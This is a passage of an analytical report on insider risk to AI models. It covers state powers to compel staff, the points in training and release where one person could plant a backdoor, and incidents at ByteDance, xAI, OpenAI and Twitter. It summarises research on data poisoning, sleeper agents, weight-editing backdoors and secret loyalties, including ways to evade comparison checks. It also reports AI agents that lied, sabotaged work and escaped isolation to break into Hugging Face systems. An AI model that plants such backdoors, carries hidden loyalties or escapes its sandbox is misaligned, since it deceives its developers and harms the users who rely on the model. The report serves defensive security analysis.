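Laboratories also give employee-like access to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers independently. Pistillo and colleagues argue that such an agent fits the usual definition of an insider risk because it has authorised access and can act against the organisation's wishes. Most US insider-risk rules refer to a "person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover agents. The memorandum concerns government agencies and their contractors, but the argument applies equally to a developer whose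 agents work on the next model. Delaney and colleagues warn that a rogue model could manipulate the training of its successors by poisoning the data or corrupting the AI-based evaluators. Models have lied and sabotaged work in controlled tests, though Pistillo and colleagues caution that this need not predict their behaviour in ordinary use. An agent has no career or shares to lose and can't go to prison, so a developer has to restrict and monitor it rather than rely on those penalties to deter it. A human insider could also get an agent to do the work and blame the agent if anyone noticed.

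### State agencies that approach individual staff

On its own territory, a government may not need to recruit anyone in the usual sense, because its officers can openly tell an employee to help. The law most often cited as giving this power is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, applies it to the companies behind China's open-weight models, but the law also imposes duties on the people who work there.

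Article 7 requires "any organisation and citizen" to "support, provide assistance, and cooperate in national intelligence work", in accordance with the law, and to "guard the secrecy of any national intelligence work that they are aware of", as translated in The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws*. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies call on organisations and citizens for this support. *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) translates the key words as "may demand", while the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* uses the milder "request".

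Other articles in the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) offer helpers much of what the lone employee lacks, which gives insiders more incentive to help and reduces their risk. Agencies may set up cooperative relationships with individuals and entrust them with work (Article 12). The state rewards major contributions (Article 9), protects helpers and their close relatives from threats (Article 23), resettles those who need it (Article 24) and compensates them for lost property (Article 25).

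People who obstruct intelligence work face a warning or up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases (Article 28). An agency can also recommend that the employer discipline them, although this would be a poor option for an agency that wants to keep the employer from finding out.

The duty of secrecy may matter more to the deterrence argument than the duty to help. Leaking state secrets about intelligence work carries similar penalties under Article 29. If an officer's request counts as such a secret, an engineer who tells a manager about it commits an offence, even if the engineer refuses to help. The company could then have strong reasons to stop the operation but no lawful way to learn about it from the engineer.

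The drafting history of China's intelligence law leaves some doubt about whether companies must assist, but very little about whether their staff must. A draft of May 2017 named "enterprises" among those who must assist, while the final text has only "organisations". Tanner saw this as a softening, but warned that officials could still pressure corporate staff by approaching them as "individuals" or "citizens". Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a briefing from Sweden's national centre on China, thinks the drafters deliberately chose a word broad enough to cover every kind of organisation.

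### How far the law compels anyone

Most of the legal argument arose over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer that Australia shut out of its 5G networks in 2018. Huawei replied that Chinese law does not authorise the government to force telecoms firms to install backdoors. It relied on an opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, which also held that Huawei's employees outside China are outside the law's jurisdiction.

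According to the Financial Times' *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, the British law firm Clifford Chance called the opinion "a sound analysis" but noted that the firm was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. Other lawyers disputed the opinion and said the law was untested on this question. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* also challenged Zhong Lun's independence because its managing partner was a deputy Party secretary. Scholars also disagreed. Don Clarke found the opinion unconvincing, while Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania largely supported Huawei's position, according to a note by Clarke reproduced in the blog post *Huawei*.

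Jeremy Daum of the website China Law Translate argued for a narrow reading in 2024. He found it far from clear that Article 7 was meant to require anyone to actively help gather information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and the penalties apply to obstruction. The requirement to act "in accordance with the law" brings in other statutes, including the one on personal data. Article 11, the best guide to what the drafters meant by intelligence, concerns conduct with foreign links that endangers national security. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University likewise argued that intelligence work under the law must be defensive.

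Tanner draws the opposite conclusion from the same gaps. The law does not define "intelligence" or "obstruction", so an official might treat a plain refusal as obstruction, and no article gives anyone an explicit right to refuse. Article 2 ties intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" idea of national security, which covers almost any subject. The Strategist points to the 2017 regulations for the Counter-Espionage Law, under which refusing legally required assistance shows an intention to obstruct. That rule covers only counter-espionage, but it makes the absence of a penalty in Article 7 less reassuring.

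The narrow reading is probably right that no article orders anyone to plant a backdoor, and The Strategist accepts that Huawei may be technically correct about this. But that offers users little protection. Daum himself thought people would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services. Carlsson attributes this difficulty to custom and the balance of power, and thinks the law confirmed an existing practice. Article 27 lets individuals report abuses and forbids retaliation, but Tanner found no procedure for stopping an improper demand or suing over one, and thought companies might be able to complain only to the agencies themselves.

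The pressure can also extend to developers in other countries. Carlsson disagrees with Zhong Lun and argues that the law applies to Chinese citizens wherever they live. She adds that family or property in China gives the authorities leverage over people of any citizenship. The NCSC, the US government's counterintelligence centre, warns that Chinese security laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist intelligence efforts. Other governments can threaten relatives too, so an employee's nationality does not reliably indicate the risk.

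### Secret orders and recruitment elsewhere

Other countries also have secret powers over companies. In the United States, the FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records without a judge's approval, and can usually forbid the recipient to reveal it. It can't use such a letter to order a company to change a product. Tanner notes that companies and foundations have brought many lawsuits against these letters and their confidentiality clauses, and sees no equivalent under the Chinese law.

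Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act comes closer to reaching individual staff. It lets the government secretly direct communications providers to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad, and the Act's definition of a provider includes a company's officers, employees and agents. If an AI developer counted as a provider, the government could in theory direct one of the developer's engineers to assist. The directive would have to concern the collection of communications, and the recipient could challenge it before a special court.

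Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets the government order technology providers to build new capabilities for its agencies, and makes it a crime to disclose such an order. Critics feared that agencies would serve orders on individual engineers without their employers' knowledge. The government denied that it would do this, and the Act forbids orders that would create a systemic weakness.

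The rules on infiltration differ more than those on secret orders. Tanner contrasts the undefined terms of the Chinese law with Executive Order 12333, which sets out the powers and limits of US intelligence agencies in detail. The order generally forbids agency staff to join an organisation in the United States without disclosing their affiliation, except under approved procedures. It nearly always forbids them to join in order to influence the organisation's activities. An agency that placed an engineer at an American developer to alter a model would appear to break this rule. But the rule covers only organisations in the United States, so it would not protect a developer in Paris or Hangzhou.

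An intelligence service can recruit foreigners abroad by paying or blackmailing them, without a law like Article 7. American and other foreign services can try this at a Chinese developer, as Chinese services can at an American one. The legal differences matter mainly for a government's power over people at home, where American companies can go to court and a Chinese engineer has very little legal recourse. Even there, outsiders can't tell from the statutes how agencies use them.

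### Why an agency might bypass management, and why it might not

The obvious reason for an agency to bypass management is secrecy. A request to the chief executive may involve lawyers, directors and technical staff, any of whom could leak it. An operation through one engineer involves far fewer people. It also makes denial easier, since executives who know nothing can truthfully tell customers and foreign legislators that they planted no backdoor. If the backdoor is discovered, the state can blame a rogue employee.

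Management might also refuse. Executives who fear for the company may stall, appeal to friends in government or move part of the business abroad. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to ask the management of a rival country's leading developer at all, because asking would expose the operation.

A cooperative company is still the easier partner, because management can assign specialists, keep the backdoor out of internal tests and carry it over into later models. A lone engineer may change teams or lose their job, and colleagues who don't know about the backdoor may accidentally erase it in later training. A government may also find an option between recruiting the whole management and recruiting a single engineer. The Strategist mentions the party secretaries and committees inside Chinese technology companies as a channel for directions outside the formal law. A committee member with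 some authority could help an agency without the chief executive learning the details.

Bypassing management also does not protect the state from the wider damage. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes China's strategy as giving the weights away, selling the products around them and owning the resulting dependency. Fedasiuk puts the Chinese share of global AI workloads at 1 percent in late 2024 and 30 percent by the end of 2025. One proven backdoor could put much of this at risk, whether or not the chief executive knew about it. The intelligence law has already had a similar effect on a smaller scale. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, argues that the countries China spies on responded to it by scrutinising Chinese citizens and companies. That reaction may have made Beijing more cautious, but it also shows that Beijing has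 misjudged such consequences before.

An intelligence service may not need a backdoor. If a model already writes insecure code as often as Hirundo found with Qwen3-Coder, the service can look for ordinary flaws in that code and exploit them, without planting anything that could be traced back to it.

If a developer's own government attempts a backdoor at all, it seems more likely to work with someone in management than to act without management's knowledge. The main exception is a narrow operation by an officer who wants results and doesn't bear the cost to the national industry. A foreign service can't work with management, so it must use an individual employee, a contractor or a stolen account. An agent whom nobody in management knows about is therefore probably more likely to work for a foreign government than for the developer's own. That could mean an American agent at a Chinese developer,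 or a Chinese agent at an American one.

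## Which points in training and release one person can reach

An insider acting without management's knowledge still needs a way to change the model. Opportunities run from the first collection of web pages to the upload of the finished weights. Few developers publish who can make changes at each stage, so the table below shows the likely arrangement at a large developer, though details will differ between companies. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights.

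| Point | Who normally has access | Is one person enough? | What could undo the change | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pre-training data | Anyone who publishes online, and the data team | Yes, but an outsider can't be sure the text gets in | Filters and later training | The documents, if the developer keeps them |
| Bought or contractor-written data | The supplier's staff and freelancers, and the developer's data buyers | Yes, with enough examples | Spot checks and later training | Delivery records, which may name only the supplier |
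| In-house post-training data | Researchers and engineers on the post-training teams | Yes | Later rounds of post-training | The examples, and any log of who added them |
| Reward and grading code | The engineers who maintain it | Yes, unless a colleague must approve changes | A corrected grader and fresh training | The code's version history |
| Stored checkpoints | Anyone who can write to the storage, including administrators | Yes | Further training, or a clean copy | A difference from earlier copies |
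| Final upload | Whoever holds the publishing account | Yes | Nothing, for users who already have the file | The published file itself |

One person may be enough to make a change at any point in training and release, but the odds that the change works and is still there when customers download the model vary a great deal from point to point.

### Public pre-training data

Developers collect web pages by the billion, so people with no access to the company can try to plant text in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation, because an outsider can't control whether the text gets through the developer's filters or has the intended effect. An employee on the data team is better placed, because they know what the filters remove and may be able to add documents after filtering.

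In the best-known experiment on this stage, from 2025, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). About 250 planted documents were enough to install a backdoor at every size, even though the larger models were trained on far more ordinary text. Banerjee and Aarne take this to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size.

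The backdoor in that study was very simple and made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues did not test models above 13 billion parameters, a more useful behaviour such as writing insecure code, or whether the backdoor would survive full post-training. Their result is good evidence that a large volume of clean text does not protect a model, but much weaker evidence that 250 documents could plant anything an intelligence service would want.

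Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour: a backdoor meant to make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The attacker could only add documents to the pre-training text, and did not know the model's design or its later training. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then put each through three stages of clean post-training to make an agent that types commands on a computer.

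With 0.1 percent of the text poisoned, the largest agent did this in 92.7 percent of test cases when the trigger was ordinary text that the victim's own request would contain. It did so in only 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. Both figures count a case as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower. Success with the ordinary trigger rose sharply with model size, from 13.1 percent for the smallest agent to 51.9 percent for the middle one and 92.7 percent for the largest.

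The 0.1 percent poisoning rate in this experiment came to roughly half a million documents. At about 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the 2025 study, the attack was far weaker but still sometimes worked. An outsider would struggle to place half a million documents unnoticed. An employee who can write to the stored text could add them in an afternoon, although a colleague who looked at the volume from each source might well ask about them. If the trend with model size continues, a large commercial model may be vulnerable to a smaller share of poisoned documents, but a 4-billion-parameter model is too small to settle that.

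### Post-training data, in-house and bought

Post-training datasets are small, so each example has more influence on the model. Because most of these datasets are private, Banerjee and Aarne think an attacker normally needs inside access, which also lets the attacker study the filters and write examples that pass them. They note an exception when a developer trains on users' ratings, since a group of outsiders could gradually shift the model by repeatedly rating bad answers highly.

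In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned models to misbehave when they saw a trigger, and called them sleeper agents. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished or nearly finished model on a small dataset.) The backdoors resisted the usual safety training, including training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that security researchers have still not agreed on a practical defence that works at scale.

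An insider who copied the 2024 method would risk being discovered, because the trigger appears in plain text in the training examples and a careful reader might find it. Researchers have since found ways to avoid this. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what the result looked like. They also describe "inductive backdoors", which a model infers from examples that contain neither the trigger nor the unwanted behaviour.

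Checking training data batch by batch could miss a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (November 2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model, which had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list included the same cue. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists without the cue to the training data, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time if the cue was present and never if it was absent.

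The proposed explanation is that the cue and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the model could link the trait to either one. With clean examples of the same task without the cue, the model learns to link the trait to the cue instead of the task. Clean data therefore strengthens the effect only if it closely resembles the poisoned data. Unrelated data weakened the effect, and too few poisoned examples produced almost none.

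An insider or a contractor could easily meet these conditions. A freelancer's examples normally go into a dataset with thousands of honest ones in the same style, the kind of mixture that made the backdoor stronger. One person may also be able to write enough examples. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the answers were outdated names of birds, and the trait was answering general questions as if it were the 19th century. Google's Gemma-3-4b showed the trait in 77 percent of responses to the cue after training on 20,000 clean examples and 600 poisoned ones. One person could write 600 of these one-line examples in a few days. With only 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same total size, the model showed the trait in under 8 percent of responses to the cue.

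A reviewer could thus train a test model on the suspicious batch alone, see nothing wrong and approve it, even if it causes harm only after merging. The experiments used small models and mostly harmless traits, so they don't show how often this would happen at a commercial developer.

### Reward and grading code

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, which may be a program or another AI model, scores each attempt. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so an engineer who can change the grader can reward unsafe behaviour without adding any text to the training data. The change can look like an honest mistake, even though the version history will show who made it.

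The closest evidence concerns coding agents that rewrite their own instructions and code to do better on a benchmark. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), researchers tampered with the benchmark so that agents scored better if they skipped the check that a website is genuine. In both poisoned runs with one Qwen model, the agent added an instruction to skip this check within two rounds of revision. Three AI reviewers examined the change and endorsed making it universal. They raised concerns about complexity and testing, and treated the change as a fix for a low score.

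This experiment was small, and the unsafe rule was in instructions or code that a person could read. Ordinary reinforcement learning would put a similar habit into the model's weights, where nobody could read it. But reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally during training. A tampered grader therefore seems better suited to making a model generally careless than to planting a behaviour for one rare trigger, unless the insider can also change the training tasks.

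### Stored checkpoints

Developers save many checkpoints, partly to recover from crashes. Anyone who can overwrite a checkpoint can change the model without touching its training data. That may include a storage administrator who knows nothing about training.

Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to weights a lower priority because they expect such changes to be easy to spot. Their examples are setting weights to zero and adding random noise. The zeros are visible in the file. Noise increases the model's error in predicting text, which developers routinely record for each checkpoint, so a sudden jump stands out. Banerjee and Aarne are probably right about both examples, but these are crude changes that damage the model.

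A much smaller change can plant a backdoor and leave the model apparently undamaged. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study published in November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues assumed an attacker who can write to the weights but can't retrain the model or alter the user's software. A neuron is a small unit inside the network that reacts to certain inputs and influences the output. The researchers rewrote a few neurons that barely affect the output on normal text, so that they pushed the model towards a chosen command when the trigger appeared.

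In an 8-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, the researchers changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the final layer. The edited model produced the command in at least 98.8 percent of triggered test cases and in none of the normal ones. The edit was less reliable in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which produced the command in 51 percent of triggered cases when the researchers fitted the edit to 23 recorded sessions and in 83.7 percent when they used about 2,400. The edited Qwen model scored close to the original on standard tests of mathematics and computer work.

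These rates measure how often the model predicted the command in recorded sessions. The triggered agents did not run freely, so the backdoor might work less often in practice. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method. Even so, Zeng and colleagues warn developers specifically about employees who can write to weights before deployment.

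Weight changes that damage a model are therefore easy to spot, but a small, targeted edit is not, at least if the developer relies on its error records. Such an edit does leave traces in the weights. *Lazare, veni foras* reports that a detector with no clean copy for comparison caught 91.4 percent of edited test checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of clean ones, though it was tested only on this kind of edit. Ordinary malware scanners don't help because the behaviour is in the weights rather than in a malicious program, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

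Comparing the file with the original works better. If two files that should be identical differ, someone has changed one of them. An insider could avoid this check by editing a checkpoint in the middle of training, because later training steps also change the weights and make the edit harder to detect by comparison. The edit might survive those steps, since training mostly adjusts neurons that affect the output on the training data, and the edited neurons stay inactive on normal text. This is a guess based on how training works, and an insider couldn't count on it either.

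*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a second Microsoft study from the same month, discusses how poisoned post-training datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's program. Many developers start from another company's open-weight model or use datasets they did not make, so an insider at an outside supplier can reach a developer's products even if the developer's own staff are all honest.

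### The final upload

The last step is publishing the weights, and a person who controls the publishing account could upload a different model. They could train the replacement separately, without interference from colleagues' data, and it would never have to go through the company's tests. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that swapping models this way could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack. Forethought suspects that leading AI companies don't yet reliably prevent swaps.

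Banerjee and Aarne also worry about swaps, and suggest defending against them with checksums, which are short codes that change if the file changes. A checksum helps only if someone other than the uploader computes it from the approved copy, because an uploader who publishes both the file and its checksum can make them match.

Swapping in altered weights at release is convenient for the insider, but it leaves a permanent record. The published file stays in circulation, and the company can compare it with its own copy at any time. But the company may have no reason to check. If it serves the approved version to its online customers, only people who download the weights get the altered one, and the company's staff may never run it.

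Zeng and colleagues point out that people often run a version of a model that somebody has compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model and then posted on a public site. That person may have no connection to the developer, in which case commercial deterrence doesn't affect them.

### Would other teams' work erase the change?

Many teams work on a large model, and it goes through several rounds of training, so it is reasonable to suspect that one person's tampering would be lost. Jason Corso doubts that current models can reliably retain conditional triggers, which supports this suspicion.

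The experiments mostly suggest that backdoors survive later training. In the largest model of Hu and colleagues, the ordinary trigger worked 92.0, 91.3 and 92.7 percent of the time after three successive stages of clean post-training. The sleeper agents of 2024 also survived safety training. This makes sense because training mainly corrects behaviour on the inputs it includes. If the data from an insider's colleagues never contains the trigger, it does little to weaken the backdoor, and the results on number lists show that it may even help the backdoor.

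Colleagues' data can weaken a backdoor if it contains the trigger. In a related test in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), researchers replaced some of the bad answers that followed a cue with good ones, and the unwanted trait weakened in every setup. A backdoor triggered by a famous company's name might therefore fade, because other teams' examples will sometimes mention that company in ordinary ways. An obscure trigger would avoid this problem, but the model may not learn it as well, as the 10.5 percent figure for the rare string suggests.

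No experiment described here reproduces the whole post-training of a large commercial model, which may involve far more data and so could erase backdoors more often than training does in small models. But an insider can reduce this risk by planting the backdoor late. If, for example, each of five remaining rounds of training had a 30 percent chance of erasing a backdoor, one planted before all five would survive about 17 percent of the time, while one planted after the last round wouldn't face this risk.

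An insider may also be able to test the trigger on internal versions of the model and try again to plant the backdoor if the trigger has stopped working. An outsider who poisoned a web page has to wait for the model's release to test it.

Changes made late in the process are less likely to last. If the developer trains its next model from scratch, an edit to the old checkpoint does not carry over. Poisoned examples can last longer because developers often reuse datasets, but they also leave evidence that an investigator can read years later.

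Having more teams gives more people a chance to notice something wrong, but it does not necessarily make discovery more likely, because each team may assume that another has checked the data it receives. It also means there are more suspects. A large developer may therefore be somewhat harder to subvert from a single early position, but an insider may find it somewhat easier to hide there.

### Why a secret loyalty is harder to plant

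Nearly all of these experiments planted a simple response to a cue. The insider decides in advance what the model will do, and the model doesn't need to understand why. The Microsoft edit is an extreme case, needing about one neuron for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the planted command. Even an edit this small can do serious damage, because a short command can fetch a much longer program from the internet.

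A model with a broad secret loyalty would have to recognise when it could help its master, work out how, and judge whether anyone would notice, so an attacker can't create one by planting a fixed command. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that poisoned web text could produce such a loyalty, since the attacker has little control over what the model learns from it. An insider in post-training has more control but would probably still need many more examples than for a fixed command, covering many kinds of situation.

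However, training a model to be loyal to someone may not take much data if loyalty is just another persona. A capable model has already learned who the major governments and companies are, what they want and how a disloyal employee behaves, so training would only have to connect that knowledge to the model's own conduct. Researchers have already fine-tuned a model to take on a historical figure's persona when a cue appears. But playing a character in a conversation is much easier than pursuing someone's interests through months of varied work while avoiding suspicion, and nobody yet knows how much easier.

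The available results are consistent with the view that broad dispositions are harder to produce, but they don't prove it. Clarke and colleagues' number lists produced German answers 72 percent of the time. When they used examples of a model cheating on its tasks to try to produce general misconduct, the rate of bad answers under the cue rose only from 6.7 to 15.7 percent. The two experiments differed in too many ways for a strict comparison. Phantom Transfer made models favour a particular country when asked about it, which is a much narrower behaviour than working for that country's government.

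Loyalties also vary in complexity. The model from the earlier example, which steers its designs towards one cloud company, needs only a consistent preference. That seems closer to favouring a country than to scheming on its behalf, so a single insider might be able to instil it. But a preference without a trigger shows up repeatedly, which makes it easier to detect. Forethought thinks that today's tests, which examine only a model's answers, could probably catch a secret loyalty, but that one triggered by a password would be very hard to find.

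Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for someone else. That judgement is less reassuring after an incident in July 2026, recounted by Zeng and colleagues. During a security evaluation with some safeguards disabled, OpenAI's agents got around their isolation and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The agents carried out a complex operation that nobody had authorised, although the incident involved no secret loyalty.

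An insider might also avoid needing many examples by changing the written principles for model behavior that some developers use in training. An AI grader scores answers against these principles, so a few altered sentences could influence a very large number of scores. One person may be able to edit the file, but it is one of the riskiest places to hide a change because it is short, written in plain language and familiar to many colleagues.

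## What known cases show

The experiments described so far show what one person could do to a model, but as of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that an insider had planted a backdoor in the weights of a released model. The known incidents at AI developers involve a disrupted research project, altered instructions and a hidden recorder. Other technology companies have had worse incidents, including secret changes to products that customers then installed.

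### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for sabotaging the training of an AI model. He was a doctoral student on a commercial technology team and was apparently unhappy with how the company allocated resources, according to Quinn's *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference*. ByteDance later sued him, alleging that he altered code to disrupt training, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. There is no sign that management knew or that anyone sent him.

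ByteDance's machine-learning team struggled to find the source of the trouble, according to a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian, relayed in Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model*. Chinese press accounts of an internal notice put the interference in June and July, so it may have gone on for several weeks. ByteDance confirmed the dismissal only in October, after rumours had spread on social media, and called reports of the damage exaggerated, according to Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. In a statement quoted by Futurism, ByteDance said the intern had "maliciously interfered" with a research project but had not affected commercial projects or the company's large models.

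ByteDance sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about 1.1 million dollars, and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that Chinese companies rarely sue interns, let alone for so much. ByteDance, which Fortune (2024) valued at more than 220 billion dollars, suffered no obvious commercial harm. That December, while the lawsuit was pending, an image-generation paper the intern had co-written won an award from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024).

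If ByteDance's account is right, an intern could change code that his colleagues relied on to train models. But his changes disrupted their work, which gave them a reason to look for the cause. A backdoor leaves training running normally, so they might not have looked for one.

### Altered instructions at xAI

Elon Musk's AI company xAI twice blamed an employee in 2025 for changes to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the developer puts before every conversation. In February, users who asked Grok to show its instructions found one to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking.

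On 14 May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI announced the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt early on 14 May, bypassing its review process. The company didn't name the person or say what happened to them.

In both cases, the only evidence that management didn't know is xAI's own statements. Some observers doubted its explanation of the May incident because Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa. Nobody outside the company could check the explanation. A company can easily blame a rogue employee, whether or not there was one. The incidents do not seem to have hurt xAI much. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million.

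That same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour with a question about Israel and Palestine. He found no instruction in the prompt that would explain it and thought it was probably unintended, though it looked like a secret loyalty. The model had apparently learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked up Musk's view when a user asked for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation and changed the prompt.

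All three episodes came to light quickly, largely because users could see Grok's searches and the instructions in the earlier incidents were in plain English. A preference for Musk's views that was stored in the weights and affected answers without any search would have been much harder to establish.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer who had a one-way ticket, is accused of planting a secret recording device in an executive meeting room, but the case against him is less clear than it looked in October. A specialist security team found the recorder while sweeping the room on 30 September 2026, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Alfozan had joined the company in July 2025 and worked on its platform for AI agents. He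 was not authorized to enter the room.

OpenAI said Alfozan had planted the device a few days earlier. But Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) says prosecutors have since reported finding hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September. If so, the recording went on for weeks before anyone noticed. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) says prosecutors also found AI-generated transcripts, which he had sorted by date and content.

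On 5 October, five days after the discovery, a camera filmed him entering the room again and looking behind the television. Forlini calls this a continued breakdown in security. It may also have been a trap. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI had put a camera in the room by then, and the company was coordinating his dismissal with the FBI. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

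Prosecutors say the former OpenAI worker was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia, according to Newsday's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). They also say a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to fly out the day after his arrest. His lawyers say the family had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and that he bought the original tickets more than two weeks before he allegedly installed the bug. Prosecutors have not said why he wanted the recordings.

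In October, Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in custody, partly because the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay whatever bond the court set. On 24 November, Tse released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). Alfozan had to pay half of the bond himself, and three old friends guaranteed the rest (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026).

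The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that the defendant was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors say their investigation isn't finished. They asked the court on 25 November to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing was set for 3 December. The allegations have not yet been tested at trial, and jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027. The charge carries a maximum sentence of five years.

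Prosecutors say Alfozan told the Saudi royal that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. If that and the bugging allegation are both true, his shares kept him at the company but did not stop him from spying on it. An insider's shares keep their value as long as nobody discovers what the insider has done.

Four days after the arrest, OpenAI said it had seen no sign that Alfozan had improperly opened or copied model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News. This is some reassurance about theft, but OpenAI did not mention changes to training data, and it made the statement early in the investigation.

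Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Most of the code was in a single shared repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights.

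Some of these employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". These accounts fit the earlier argument that managers have weaker reasons to check their staff than the company's total loss would suggest. However, most of the testimony is anonymous, and it concerns who could read code rather than who could change a model.

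### Paid informants at Twitter

An older case shows that a government can buy access to private data through a technology company's employees. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, Saudi officials persuaded two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015 to look up private information about users who had criticised the Saudi government. Both used their ordinary staff credentials. Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships in the Middle East. The complaint alleges that Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, looked up more than 6,000 accounts.

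Abouammo was paid fairly little. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty* describes a watch he valued at 42,000 dollars and two payments of 100,000 dollars into an account in his father's name. *SCOTUS* (2026), a legal summary of his later appeal, puts the transfers at 300,000 dollars in total. That total is more than the 200,000 dollars the engineer in the earlier illustration expected to lose by ruining a company worth 20 billion dollars.

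According to a 2018 New York Times report, Twitter learned of the scheme from Western intelligence officials, who warned the company in late 2015, about a year after the first bribe. The day after managers confronted him, Alzabarah flew out of the country and resigned by email on the way. US authorities believe he is in Saudi Arabia, so the charges against him haven't been tested in court.

The FBI did not arrest Abouammo until November 2019. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a foreign agent and of several other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to more than three years in prison, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025). In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had brought one charge, over a falsified invoice, in the wrong place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted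 Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). The case then went back to the appeal court, eleven years after the offences.

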